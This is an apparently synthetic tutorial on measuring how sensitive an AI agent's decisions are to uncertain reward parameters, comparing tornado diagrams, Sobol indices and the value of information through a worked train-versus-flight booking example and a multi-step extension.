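# Measuring how sensitive an AI agent's decisions are to uncertainty in its reward parameters

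## Uncertain reward parameters and the decisions they affect

Sensitivity analysis measures how a model's results depend on uncertain inputs. Engineers, economists and medical researchers use it to find out which unknowns deserve further study. It also applies to an AI agent that acts for a person, because the agent relies on a model of what the person values, and the numbers in that model are usually uncertain. Some of these numbers affect what the agent does, but others make no difference to its choices, however wrong they are, so the person gains nothing by spending time supplying them.

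Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*, reports that OpenAI's agents, called Dots, already send emails and make purchases for users who give them access to their accounts. An agent that buys a ticket has to weigh price, time and comfort, and its user may never have said how much of one to give up for another.

### Rewards, policies and expected value

A reward function is a formula that assigns a number to each outcome, with higher numbers for better outcomes. Often it is a weighted sum. Shi and Knox (2026), in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, take the example of a car journey and reduce it to things one can measure: the duration in seconds, the cost in dollars, the sharpest acceleration (a stand-in for the risk of collision) and the passenger's satisfaction. If x₁ to xₙ are the measurements and w₁ to wₙ the weights, the reward is

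R(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Each weight is a reward parameter (also called a preference parameter), a number that sets how much one thing counts. Only the ratios between the weights affect a choice, because doubling every weight doubles the reward of every option and leaves their ranking unchanged.

Governments measure one such parameter, the value of an hour of travel time saved, to judge plans for roads and railways. The UK Department for Transport's *Provision of market research for value of travel time savings and reliability* (2015) defines it as the amount a traveller would pay for the saving. The results in *Understanding and Valuing Impacts of Transport Investment*, in 2010 prices, are £10.01 an hour for commuting, £4.57 for other journeys outside work, and more than £25 for business trips of over 100 kilometres. Suppose an agent must choose between two routes, one of which is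 an hour quicker but costs £7 more. It should take the quicker route for the average commuter and the slower one for the average leisure traveller. If the quicker route costs only £3 more, the agent should take it for both, so it doesn't need to know which traveller it is serving.

A policy is a rule that determines what the agent does in each situation. For a single booking, choosing a policy means picking an option. An agent that acts over many steps collects reward along the way, and its policy must cover every situation it might reach.

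Usually the agent knows neither the outcome of its choice nor the exact reward parameters, and the standard way to handle both is to take averages. Boutilier (2002), in *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems*, sets this out for a system that decides on behalf of a user. Let p(i | d) be the probability that decision d leads to outcome i, and let uᵢ be the worth of that outcome to the user. The expected value of d is then

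EU(d, u) = Σᵢ p(i | d) uᵢ

Because u is unknown, the system uses a probability distribution over its possible values. The prior is the distribution it has before asking any questions. The expected value of d under uncertainty is the average of EU(d, u) over the prior, and the best decision is the one with the highest average. Because EU is linear in u, this average depends only on the mean of each uᵢ, so an agent that must decide immediately can replace each uncertain worth with its mean. The spread around the mean matters only when the agent can learn something before it chooses.

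Averaging over different possible preferences also assumes that their utilities are measured in the same unit. Boutilier acknowledges that this assumption is not trivial and suggests that anyone troubled by it think of u as money.

An agent usually has to ask to learn more about its reward parameters. Preference elicitation means learning these parameters by asking people questions, called queries, or by collecting their choices. In Boutilier's model, every query has a cost, which covers the user's mental effort and time as well as any computation, and the answer may be wrong. The agent can skip many queries. If an outcome cannot occur in the current situation, its value to the user does not affect the decision, and even a relevant answer may improve the decision by less than the query's cost.

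### Where the uncertainty comes from

Designers often cannot state exact weights, even for purposes they understand well. Regan and Boutilier (2012), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, give three reasons. People find it extremely hard to turn "good" and "bad" into precise numbers. They may have to supply many numbers, in the worst case one for every action in every situation. They also tend to confuse the reward of being in a situation with its usefulness for reaching other good situations.

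Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, tested this difficulty with 11 practitioners of reinforcement learning, the training of agents by reward. All held advanced degrees. Each had to set eight reward weights for Lunar Lander, a simulation in which a craft should land between two flags, so that the reward agreed with an expert's preferences between pairs of video clips. The researchers then trained agents on the resulting rewards. Five participants saw only the total reward their weights gave each clip, and their agents landed on the pad in 20% of trials on average. The other six also saw a score for overall agreement with the expert, and their agents landed on the pad in 63% of trials.

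The groups are very small. The standard error on the 20% is 20 percentage points, as it would be if one participant had succeeded completely and the other four had failed. Both groups made a similar number of adjustments to the weights, averaging 50 without the score and 44 with it.

If skilled people have this much trouble, an agent has reason not to take their weights at face value. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes that the agent treat the weights as evidence of what the designers want. Designers choose weights with particular situations in mind, so the weights are informative about those situations and much less informative about others, such as a type of terrain the designers never considered.

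Uncertainty also arises because users differ. Language models are commonly trained on human judgements by fitting one reward function to everybody's comparisons. According to *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026), this produces a generic reward in which the differences between users disappear. *Personalized Alignment Revisited* (2026) cites a growing body of work that makes a similar criticism about users who disagree systematically. In the British travel figures, the average value of an hour for an equal mix of commuters and leisure travellers is £7.29, which fits neither group. For an agent that meets a new user, the spread of values across the population is a more accurate starting point than the average, and it can serve as the prior.

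All this assumes that the user has a definite value for the agent to discover. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *How Constraints and Preferences Shape Travel Planning*, interviewed eight travellers and nine professional travel agents, and found that people often formed their preferences while planning. The professionals asked about these preferences and pointed out conflicts, while the AI tools the travellers tried tended to rush to an itinerary. The travellers' sessions took place in 2024, so the criticism of the tools may be out of date. The finding about how people form preferences is harder to dismiss, and it counts against models like Boutilier's, in which the user's utilities stay fixed throughout. A prior over fixed numbers is probably a fair approximation for a single booking, but a poorer one for a holiday planned over several weeks.

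Finally, an agent may have to infer rewards from a limited record of what people chose. Each choice rules out only some values. A traveller who pays £6 to save an hour values that hour at £6 or more, which could mean £7 or £36. In *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) study the general problem, in which demonstrations of a task or comparisons between two courses of action leave a whole set of equally plausible rewards. They observe that most existing methods pick an arbitrary member of that set and treat it as the true reward. How much harm this does depends on how the reward is used. If another route that saves an hour costs £3 extra, every value in the traveller's remaining range favours it, so any pick leads to the same decision. If it costs £20 extra, the decision depends on which value the agent picks, and the agent may well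 get it wrong.

Lazzati and Metelli assign no probabilities to the members of the set and guard against the worst one, whereas Boutilier averages over a prior. Research on elicitation uses both approaches.

### Changing the value and changing the decision

A parameter's effect on the value the agent expects can be very different from its effect on what the agent should do.

*Sensitivity measures for engineering and environmental decision support* (Straub, Betz and colleagues, 2025) uses the search for a nuclear waste repository site in Switzerland to illustrate the difference between affecting an estimate and affecting a decision. Earlier studies had identified three possible underground sites. One criterion for choosing between them was the probability, assessed by geologists, that erosion would expose the repository within a million years. A geological factor may have a large effect on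 that probability without changing which site ranks first, for instance because it raises the risk equally at all three. A factor with a smaller effect may be more likely to change the choice of site, and Straub and colleagues argue that further study should focus on such factors. They call a factor's potential to change the choice its decision sensitivity, a term they take from *Sensitivity Analysis and the Expected Value of Perfect Information* by Felli and Hazen (1998), who worked on medical decisions.

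An agent with two options, A and B, should choose A whenever the expected value of A minus the expected value of B is positive. A parameter that adds the same amount to both options cancels out, whatever its size, so it can't affect the choice. A parameter that does change the difference may still never change its sign, as when the quicker route cost £3 more and the hour was worth either £4.57 or £10.01.

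Decision analysts have long distinguished a parameter's effect on value from its effect on the decision. In *Sensitivity analysis in decision circuits*, Bhattacharjya and Shachter (2012) separately compute how changing a parameter affects the value and the optimal strategy. *Decision Flexibility* (2013) separates inputs whose uncertainty could affect the output from those for which reducing uncertainty could change the recommendation. The size of the improvement also matters, since a change of decision that gains the user a few pence is hardly worth asking them a question. MUCM's *Discussion*, part of an online guide to uncertainty in computer simulations, counts uncertainty about an input as important if removing it should lead to much better decisions.

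This distinction matters in practice for reward elicitation. In simulations, Regan and Boutilier found good policies while most of the original uncertainty about the rewards remained, because their method concentrated its queries on the few rewards that affected the choice of policy. Analysts have several measures for finding such parameters, from tornado diagrams to the value of information, but these can give different answers even in a small example.

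### A trip to book

Researchers often use travel tasks to test agents that must find out what a user wants. In *AcCoRD* (2026), for example, the user has preferences, such as the airline or the type of hire car, but leaves them out of the first request.

Suppose an agent has to book a trip by either train or plane. The train is worth M pounds to the user and the flight is worth M + 4 + s + h. The 4 is an advantage of the flight that the agent is sure of. M, s and h are reward parameters, and the agent's prior for them is as follows.

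| Parameter | Meaning | Possible values (£) | Mean (£) |
|---|---|---|---|
| M | worth of the trip itself | 200 or 600, with equal chance | 400 |
| s | taste for early arrival | −6 or +6, with equal chance | 0 |
| h | attitude to flying | +5 with probability 0.9, −45 with probability 0.1 | 0 |

The three parameters are independent, so an agent that learns one learns nothing about the other two. Under this prior, nine in ten users moderately like flying and one in ten strongly dislikes it. The two possibilities cancel exactly in expectation, because 0.9 × 5 and 0.1 × 45 both equal 4.5.

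With every parameter at its mean, the train is worth £400 and the flight £404, so the agent books the flight unless it learns more.

M has by far the largest effect on the value that the agent expects. The flight is worth £204 if the trip turns out to be worth £200, and £604 if the trip turns out to be worth £600. But M doesn't affect the choice between the train and the flight, because it changes the value of both by the same amount and the flight stays £4 ahead. If the user could also stay at home and do something worth £300 for certain, the best choice would depend on M. Both the train and the flight would be better than staying at home if M were £600, and worse if M were £200.

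The other two parameters, s and h, do not cancel. If the agent learned only that s is −6, which has an even chance of being true, the flight's expected lead of £4 would become a deficit of £2, and the agent should book the train. If it learned only that h is −45, which has a one in ten chance, the deficit would be £41. The user is busy and will answer only one question, so the agent must choose which parameter to ask about.

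## Tornado diagrams, variance shares and the value of information

A simple way to compare M, s and h is to change each in turn and see how far the result moves. A tornado diagram is a bar chart of these movements. YHEC's *Tornado diagram* (2016), a glossary entry from a British health-economics consultancy, describes how to build one. For each parameter the analyst picks two values that are plausible but extreme, and calculates the output at both while the other parameters keep their central values. A horizontal bar joins the two results. The widest bars go at the top, which gives the chart its funnel shape. If f is the output, the width of the bar for parameter θᵢ is

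swingᵢ = | f(θᵢ high, others central) − f(θᵢ low, others central) |

If the output is the flight's worth to the user, M has a swing of £400. Moving h from −45 to +5 takes the output from £359 to £409, a swing of £50, and moving s from −6 to +6 takes it from £398 to £410, a swing of £12. An agent that used its one question on the parameter with the widest bar would ask about M, whose value cannot change the booking.

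The diagram is calculated correctly, but it plots the wrong output. The booking depends only on the flight's lead over the train, L = 4 + s + h. M does not appear in L, so it has no bar in a diagram of L. The bar for h runs from −£41 to £9, and the bar for s runs from −£2 to £10. Both cross zero, so either parameter could make the train the better choice. With three or more options, the agent needs a separate diagram to compare the option it currently prefers with each alternative.

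The point where a bar crosses zero matters as well as the bar's width. *A Bayesian Approach to Sensitivity Analysis* (Felli and Hazen, 1999) describes an older family of measures based on the distance between a parameter's central value and the threshold at which another option becomes best. Here that distance is a fall of £4 for both s and h, so these measures can't distinguish the two parameters, even though h can fall by £45 and s by only £6.

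A tornado diagram shows the output only at the two ends of each variable's range, so it can miss a dip in the middle. *Spiderplots versus Tornado Diagrams for Sensitivity Analysis* recommends using two charts together, the tornado to summarise many variables and the spiderplot to show a few more fully. L is a plain sum, so nothing is hidden in the middle of its bars. The more serious omission is that a tornado doesn't show probability. The bar for h reaches −£41, with no sign that only one user in ten is at that end.

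### The probability of a decision change

Probabilistic sensitivity analysis brings the probabilities in. The analyst draws all the uncertain parameters from their distributions many times, recalculates the value of every option for each draw, and studies the spread. One product of this is the probability that learning a parameter would change the decision. Straub and colleagues write it as

DCᵢ = Pr( a*(θᵢ) ≠ a* )

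where a* is the best option under the prior and a*(θᵢ) is the best option for an agent that knows θᵢ and still averages over everything else. For s the probability is 0.5, because the agent would switch to the train whenever s turned out to be −6. For h it is 0.1 and for M it is 0.

On this measure the agent should ask about s, but that would be a poor use of the question. A switch prompted by s gains only £2 on average, against £41 for one prompted by h. Most switches prompted by s are also mistakes, because nine in ten of the users with s = −6 have h = +5, and for them the flight was still £3 better. The average gain is positive only because the remaining one in ten gain £47 each (0.1 × 47 − 0.9 × 3 = 2). An agent that knew all three parameters would change the booking for only 10% of users.

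Straub and colleagues regard the value of information as the more relevant measure, but they find the probability useful for explaining results, because people accept a remaining uncertainty more readily when it is unlikely to affect the decision.

### Variance shares

A Sobol index is the share of an output's variance that is due to one parameter. For an output Y it is

Sᵢ = Var( E[Y | θᵢ] ) / Var(Y)

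To calculate the numerator, one averages Y over the other parameters at each value of θᵢ and takes the variance of those averages. Dividing this by the total variance of Y gives the first-order index. *Robustness of the Sobol' indices to distributional uncertainty* (Hart and Gremaud, 2018) also gives the total index, the share of variance that would remain if one knew every parameter except θᵢ. When the parameters are independent, the difference between the two indices measures how much θᵢ interacts with the others. In the travel example, the parameters' effects add up without interacting, so the two indices are equal.

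The variance of M is 200² = 40,000, that of s is 6² = 36, and that of h is 0.9 × 5² + 0.1 × 45² = 225. The total variance of the flight's worth is 40,261, to which M contributes 99.4%, h 0.6% and s 0.1%. The total variance of the lead L is 261, to which h contributes 86%, s 14% and M nothing.

So the choice of output again determines whether M ranks first or last. On L, the index ranks h above s, which the probability of a decision change did not. But the index measures a share of variance rather than an amount of benefit, so the agent cannot judge from an index of 86% whether the question is worth a minute of the user's time.

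### The value of perfect information

Felli and Hazen argue that a measure of sensitivity should reflect both how likely a change of decision is and how much it would gain. The expected value of partial perfect information, or EVPPI, does this. It is the expected gain from learning one parameter exactly before deciding:

EVPPI(θᵢ) = E[ maxₐ E[Vₐ | θᵢ] ] − maxₐ E[Vₐ]

Here Vₐ is the value of option a. The first term is what the agent expects if it learns θᵢ and then picks the best option for that value, averaged over the prior. The second is what it expects if it decides now. M cancels, so the train can count as 0 and the flight as L.

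Suppose the agent learns h before it books. With probability 0.9 it finds that h is +5, books the flight and expects to do £9 better than the train. With probability 0.1 it finds that h is −45 and books the train, which counts as £0. The average is 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 0 = £8.10. Deciding now gives an expected £4, so the EVPPI of h is £4.10. The same steps give an EVPPI of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 − 4 = £1 for s and 4 − 4 = £0 for M.

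Felli and Hazen point out that the EVPPI equals the probability of a decision change times the average payoff forgone by not changing, which gives the same figures more quickly. The EVPPI is 0.1 × £41 for h and 0.5 × £2 for s, so if the user will answer only one question, the agent should ask about flying.

| Measure | M | s | h |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado swing, flight's worth | £400 | £12 | £50 |
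| Tornado swing, flight's lead | 0 | £12 | £50 |
| Probability of decision change | 0 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Sobol index, flight's worth | 99.4% | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| Sobol index, flight's lead | 0 | 14% | 86% |
| EVPPI | 0 | £1.00 | £4.10 |

The expected value of perfect information, or EVPI, is the gain from learning every uncertain parameter. If h is +5, the flight leads by £15 or £3, depending on s, and is the better choice either way. If h is −45, it trails by £35 or £47. The agent's average is therefore 0.45 × 15 + 0.45 × 3 = £8.10, and the EVPI is 8.10 − 4 = £4.10. This equals the EVPPI of h because learning s adds nothing once the agent knows h, even though learning s alone is worth £1.

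The EVPPIs of separate parameters therefore need not sum to the value of learning them all. Here they sum to £5.10, which is too high. The sum can also be too low. Suppose the flight's sure advantage were £10 and the only uncertain parameters were s and a second taste with the same two values, −6 and +6. Either one alone would leave the flight at least £4 ahead, so each has an EVPPI of zero, and neither tornado bar reaches zero. But in one case in four both are −6 and the train is £2 better, so learning the pair is worth 50p. An agent that examined parameters only one at a time would drop both. This is why Straub and colleagues define the measure for groups of parameters. An agent that can ask several questions needs either group values or a fresh calculation after each answer.

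The EVPI also depends on which uncertainties are counted as learnable. A user can say how much they dislike delays but not whether tomorrow's flight will be late. Straub and colleagues recommend averaging over pure chance first, then calculating the value of resolving the remaining uncertainty. In their worked example of a protection system, counting the random load on the system as learnable raises the EVPI from €0.92 million to €2.3 million, but no one could obtain the information that accounts for the increase.

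### Why information never has a negative value

The expected value of learning θᵢ cannot be negative, because the agent can always ignore what it learns and keep its original choice, a*. *Decision-theoretic reliability sensitivity* (Straub, Ehre and Papaioannou, 2021) gives a short proof. For any value of θᵢ, a* is among the options, so the best option has an expected value at least as high as that of a*. The expected value of learning θᵢ is the average of the differences between the two, which are all zero or more.

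The result holds on average under the agent's own prior, before subtracting any penalty for asking. Some users can still do worse. For example, a user with s = −6 and h = +5 gets a worse booking from an agent that has learned only s. If the prior is wrong, the average user may do worse too.

The EVPPI of θᵢ is also an upper limit on the value of an imperfect answer about θᵢ. An agent that knew θᵢ exactly could reproduce the imperfect answer by adding the right amount of random error, and then act on it, so exact knowledge must be worth at least as much. Jackson, Presanis and colleagues (2017) explain in *Value of Information* that this limit requires the data to inform only θᵢ, meaning that they provide no further information about the other parameters once θᵢ is known. A remark that reveals a dislike of both airports and early mornings does not meet this condition, so it can be worth more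 than exact knowledge of either parameter alone, though never more than the EVPI.

Because EVPPI is an upper bound on the value of an answer, it is often all the agent needs to calculate. If the user's effort in answering a question would outweigh its EVPPI, the agent can drop the question without working out how reliable the answer would be.

### The value of an imperfect answer

The expected value of sample information, or EVSI, is the expected gain from an imperfect answer or a limited set of data. Papers on queries call it EVOI or VoI. If y is the answer,

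EVSI = E[ maxₐ E[Vₐ | y] ] − maxₐ E[Vₐ]

where the outer average runs over the answers the agent might receive. Suppose the agent asks whether the user strongly dislikes flying, and the answer is wrong 20% of the time whatever the truth. Bayes' rule gives the agent's beliefs after each answer.

The agent first calculates the joint probabilities. The probability that the user dislikes flying and says so is 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08. The probability that the user likes flying but gives the wrong answer is 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18. The probability of a "yes" is therefore 0.08 + 0.18 = 0.26, and the probability that a user who says "yes" really dislikes flying is 0.08 / 0.26, or about 31%. The average of h after a "yes" is then (0.08 × (−45) + 0.18 × 5) / 0.26, or about −£10.38. The table shows both cases.

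| Answer | Joint probability with h = +5 | Joint probability with h = −45 | Probability of the answer | Mean of h after it | Flight's expected lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | 0.72 | 0.02 | 0.74 | £3.65 | £7.65 |
| Yes | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.26 | −£10.38 | −£6.38 |

After "no" the agent books the flight, and after "yes" it books the train. Its expected result is 0.74 × 7.65 + 0.26 × 0 = £5.66. Subtracting the £4 it would get without asking leaves an EVSI of £1.66. Most people who say "yes" like flying, but the agent is still right to book them on the train, because the minority who answer truthfully would lose so much on the flight.

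With an error rate of 30%, the same steps give a "yes" probability of 0.34 and an expected lead of −£1.29 after "yes". The EVSI falls to £0.44, below the £1 that a perfect answer about s would be worth. For an error rate e, the EVSI in pounds is 4.1 − 12.2e until it reaches zero at about 34%. Between that rate and 50%, the answer still shifts the agent's beliefs, but never far enough to change the booking.

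The value of asking about s is less robust to wrong answers. If answers about s are also wrong 20% of the time, then after hearing that the user does not like arriving early, the agent assigns 80% probability to s = −6. The mean of s is then −£3.60 and the flight still leads by 40p, so the answer is worth nothing. An agent that compared £1.66 for a realistic answer about h with £1 for a perfect answer about s would therefore overstate the relative value of asking about s.

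Jackson and colleagues subtract the cost of collecting the data from the EVSI to get the expected net benefit of sampling. If we value the user's effort in answering at 50p, the question about flying is worth asking at an error rate of 20% but not at 30%.

### When variance shares and information values agree

The Sobol index and the EVPPI are the same measure for one kind of decision. In this kind, the agent sets a number a, such as a room temperature, and the loss is the squared distance between a and the user's ideal Y, (Y − a)².

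1. Without information the best a is the mean E[Y], and the expected loss is Var(Y).
2. If the agent knows θᵢ, the best a is E[Y | θᵢ], and the expected loss is the average of Var(Y | θᵢ).
3. The EVPPI is the reduction in expected loss, Var(Y) − E[ Var(Y | θᵢ) ]. By the law of total variance this equals Var( E[Y | θᵢ] ).
4. If the agent knows everything, the loss is zero, so the EVPI is Var(Y).

Dividing the EVPPI by the EVPI gives Var( E[Y | θᵢ] ) / Var(Y), the first-order Sobol index. If the agent had to estimate L under this loss, h would account for 225 / 261 of the EVPI and s for 36 / 261, as in the table of measures.

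For the booking, the corresponding ratios are 4.1 / 4.1 = 100% for h and 1.0 / 4.1 = 24% for s. They differ from 86% and 14% because the best temperature shifts with every change in belief, and each shift reduces the loss, while the best booking changes only when the expected lead changes sign. Information therefore improves the booking only when it moves the expected lead past zero, and the gain grows with the distance past zero, not with its square.

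This can reverse the ranking. Suppose the signs of h are reversed, so that nine in ten users mildly dislike flying (h = −5) and one in ten loves it (h = +45). The mean is still 0 and the variance is still 225, so h keeps its 86% share, and its tornado bar is still £50 wide. But if the agent learns that h is −5, the train is only £1 better, so the EVPPI of h is 0.9 × 1 = £0.90. The EVPPI of s is still £1, so asking about early arrival is now worth slightly more, even though h has the wider bar, the larger share of variance and the higher probability of changing the decision (0.9 against 0.5).

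The ranking does hold in an important special case. Suppose there are two options and the expected lead after learning θᵢ follows a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation σᵢ. With z = |m| / σᵢ, the EVPPI is

σᵢ [ φ(z) − z Φ(−z) ]

where φ is the standard normal density and Φ its cumulative distribution. This increases with σᵢ, and so does the Sobol index on the lead, so both put the parameters in the same order. The proportions can still be far apart. Borgonovo, Hazen and Plischke, in *A Common Rationale for Global Sensitivity Analysis*, work through a model with 21 correlated normal inputs in three groups of seven, where the choice is between the output and zero. An input in the first group has an index of 0.309 and an information value of 0.265. For the third group the index is 0.092, less than a third as large, and the formula gives an information value of about 0.010,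 less than a twentieth as large. Their table prints 0.001 for that last figure, which would place the third group below the second, contrary to the indices. It is very probably a misprint, since the means that reproduce the table's other two information values give 0.010.

An agent choosing between two policies could therefore use Sobol indices on the lead for a rough first ranking if its uncertainty is close to normally distributed. When a few users hold extreme preferences, as in the travel example, it should calculate the EVPPI.

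### Estimating the values from samples

The travel example has eight combinations of parameters, few enough to list by hand. Realistic models have continuous parameters, and the first term of the EVPPI is then hard to compute because it contains an average inside a maximum inside another average.

The direct method is nested sampling. The analyst draws a value of θᵢ, holds it fixed, draws the remaining parameters J times, averages each option's value over those draws and records the highest average. Repeating this for K values of θᵢ and averaging the recorded values gives the first term. This takes J × K runs of the model. If each run simulates 10,000 patients and J and K are both 1,000, the analysis requires ten billion patient simulations.

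Using fewer inner draws biases the estimate upward, because each average is slightly wrong by chance and the maximum tends to pick whichever option chance has favoured. This could mislead an agent about the parameter M, whose true EVPPI is zero. With 10 inner draws, the nested method would estimate it at about £0.76 on average, three quarters of the true EVPPI of s, because in some batches several draws of h happen to be −45 and the train looks better.

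Strong, Oakley and Brennan (2013), in *Estimating Multiparameter Partial Expected Value of Perfect Information*, avoid the inner loop by means of regression. They start from a single set of N samples, the one that a probabilistic sensitivity analysis produces anyway. For each sample they write

Vₐ(θ) = gₐ(θᵢ) + error

where gₐ(θᵢ) is the expected value of option a given θᵢ. The error averages zero, so a flexible regression of the option's value on θᵢ recovers gₐ. If ĝₐ is the fitted curve, the estimate is

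EVPPI(θᵢ) ≈ (1/N) Σₙ maxₐ ĝₐ(θᵢ⁽ⁿ⁾) − maxₐ (1/N) Σₙ ĝₐ(θᵢ⁽ⁿ⁾)

For the booking, the agent would draw a few thousand users from its prior, calculate L for each, and regress L on h. Since h has only two values, the regression gives the average L for each value, about £9 and −£41. The agent would then replace the negative average with zero, average over the users, and subtract the overall mean of L, which gives about £4.10. It can use the same samples for s, M and any group of parameters.

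Strong and colleagues compared regression with nested sampling on a medical decision model with 19 parameters, allowing each method 10,000 runs. For one pair of parameters, the true EVPPI was £248. Nested sampling with 10 inner draws gave £352, while regression gave £235, with a standard error of £16 and a bias of less than £2. Nested sampling needed about ten million runs to match the regression's accuracy. In a second, slower model, ten million runs took 1.8 hours. The regression took about a second with a generalized additive model, which adds up smooth curves, and about three minutes with a Gaussian process, which works better when many parameters interact.

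Such calculations are now routine. The University of Sheffield's web tool *SAVI* (2025) takes an uploaded set of samples and returns EVPPIs within seconds. It uses additive models for small groups of parameters and Gaussian processes for larger ones. With Gaussian processes, it uses only the first 7,500 samples, because the method has to invert a matrix with a row for every sample.

If the fitted regression curve misses a bend in the true one, the estimate is biased, so the analyst should check the residuals for leftover patterns. As a safeguard, Straub and colleagues propose using the curve only to pick the best option for each sample, then scoring that option with the value the model computed for it. An error in the curve then matters only where it leads to the wrong option.

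Regression reduces computation even more for EVSI, because the nested method has to update the prior for every possible set of data. Strong, Oakley and colleagues (2015), in *Estimating the Expected Value of Sample Information*, instead simulate one set of data for each sampled user or patient and regress the option's value on those data, or on a summary of them. For the question about flying, the agent would give each simulated user an answer with a 20% chance of error, then average L separately over those who said "yes" and those who said "no". The averages would be about −£6.38 and £7.65, and the agent would not have to apply Bayes' rule explicitly.

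In their test, a study of 60 patients to measure a side effect had an EVSI of about $5,580 per patient by regression and $5,569 by nested sampling. With a million simulated studies, the regression took 8 seconds of computing time and nested sampling took nearly five days. The EVPPI for the same parameter was $6,280, so the 60-patient study would have provided about 89% of the value of knowing the parameter perfectly.

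Recent papers extend the regression estimator to data that are less tidy than a trial's. *Calculating the Expected Value of Sample Information accounting for missing data* (2026) applies it when some data are missing, for example because people skipped questions. *Calculating the Expected Value of Sample Information for Observational Studies* (2026) applies it to studies affected by confounding, in which a third factor influences both the supposed cause and the outcome. An agent that learns from past bookings faces a similar problem, since a user may have taken the train only because the flight was full.

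*Nested Expectations with Kernel Quadrature* (2025) improves the nested method by replacing its plain averages with weighted ones that exploit the smoothness of the model. Taking the maximum over options puts a kink in an otherwise smooth function, so the outer average requires a weaker smoothness assumption than the inner ones.

### Javelin diagrams

A tornado diagram is easy to read but doesn't show probabilities, while an EVPPI is a single number that doesn't show what produced it. *Javelin Diagrams* (Felli and Hazen, 2004) combines the two in a chart that keeps a bar for each parameter and adds the probability of a decision change and the information value.

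The natural output for the booking is the expected gain from switching to the train, −L. For h, the shaft of the javelin runs from −£9 to £41. The head sits on the part above zero, where switching is better. Its height is the probability that the gain is positive, 0.1, and its area is the average gain, £4.10. For s, the shaft runs from −£10 to £2, and the head has height 0.5 and area £1. M is just a point at −£4, with no shaft or head. The diagram shows that learning s would change the booking more often than learning h, but for a much smaller gain each time.

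The direction of the comparison matters when reading such a chart. *Javelin diagrams* (Detilleux, 2004) uses javelins for a decision about whether to treat calves for a respiratory disease based on a lung test. With all inputs uncertain, the chart for Holstein calves ran from −€128 to €112, with a head of height 50% and area €24.29. The head covers the cases that favour treatment, which the vet already expected to be better by €2.31. Its area includes that advantage, so the value of information is €24.29 − €2.31. The corresponding calculation for the trip is £8.10 − £4.

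### Inputs, and what happens when they are wrong

A tornado diagram needs only a low, a central and a high value for each parameter, so it is the easiest measure to set up and also the easiest to distort. If an analyst varied s between −3 and +3, the lead would range from £1 to £7 and s would appear irrelevant. Varying every parameter by the same percentage of its central value is worse, because s and h have central values of zero and would get no bars. Minimax regret methods, which guard against the worst reward still considered possible, also use no probabilities and depend similarly on their bounds.

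The other measures need a full probability distribution over the parameters, including any correlations. A Sobol index also needs a single output, while the probability of a decision change and the EVPPI need the value of every option. Comparing the EVPPI with the cost of asking requires those values to be in a meaningful unit, such as pounds. EVSI also needs a model of how answers depend on the truth. An agent that assumed perfect answers about flying would value the question at £4.10, but with 30% errors the question is worth £0.44.

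An error in the prior for one parameter can distort the EVPPI of another. Suppose the agent believes that only 5% of users strongly dislike flying. The flight's expected lead rises from £4 to £6.50, and the EVPPI of h falls by half, to £2.05. The EVPPI of s falls from £1 to zero, because even s = −6 now leaves the flight 50p ahead. The Sobol index of h on the lead falls only from 86% to 77%.

One remedy is to test how much the results depend on the prior. Hart and Gremaud look for the change in the distribution, within a chosen limit, that would alter a Sobol index most. They recalculate the index by reweighting samples they already have, so the test needs no further model runs. An agent could reweight its simulated users in the same way and see whether the ranking of its EVPPIs changes.

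However, reweighting cannot add people who are missing from the samples. Suppose a developer builds the prior from five trial users. The chance that none of them strongly dislikes flying is 0.9⁵, or 59%. In that case, the agent would be certain that h is +5. The flight would lead by £3 even for users who don't value arriving early, and every EVPPI would be zero. The agent would ask no questions and book every user on the flight, including the one in ten who would have paid £41 on average to avoid it.

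## Theory for agents that act over many steps: reward changes, policies and the best question

The booking was a single choice, so the agent could list its options and compare them. An agent that acts over many steps has far more options, because each action affects the situations it meets later. The standard model of such a problem is the Markov decision process (MDP). It has six parts:

- a set of states, which are the situations the agent can be in
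- a set of actions
- the dynamics, which give the probability of each next state for every current state and action
- a reward r(s, a) for taking action a in state s
- the probability of starting in each state
- a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, which multiplies a reward once for every step the agent has to wait for it.

The value of a policy is the total discounted reward it earns on average. An MDP with only ten states and three actions in each has 3¹⁰ = 59,049 policies that assign one action to each state.

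### Value as reward times visitation frequency

The problem becomes simpler if one separates how often things happen from how much they are worth. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) does this with the visitation frequency of each state and action under a policy π:

η(s, a) = Σₜ γᵗ Pr(the agent is in state s and takes action a at step t)

The value of the policy is then the sum of all the rewards, each multiplied by its frequency:

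V(π) = Σ η(s, a) r(s, a)

The frequencies depend on the policy and the dynamics but not on the rewards. An agent that knows the dynamics can therefore calculate a policy's frequencies once and reuse them for every reward function it considers possible. If the reward is a weighted sum of measurements, the value is a sum of their discounted totals with the same weights. For example, the weight on delay multiplies the total discounted delay that the policy causes.

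Suppose the flight in the travel example has a connection, which the user misses one time in five. If that happens, the agent must choose between an airport hotel, which costs the user £60, and a night bus, which is as bad as losing £b. Before counting the loss from a missed connection, the flight is worth £f more to the user than the train. Under the agent's prior, f is equally likely to be 5 or 15, b is equally likely to be 20 or 120, and the two are independent. The trip has at most two steps, so the example needs no discounting.

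| Policy | Frequency of flight | Frequency of hotel | Frequency of bus | Value relative to the train |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fly, hotel if stranded | 1 | 0.2 | 0 | f − 12 |
| Fly, bus if stranded | 1 | 0 | 0.2 | f − 0.2b |

The cost of the bus can vary by £100, ten times as much as f. But the user takes the bus on at most one trip in five, so this variation changes the value of a policy by at most £20.

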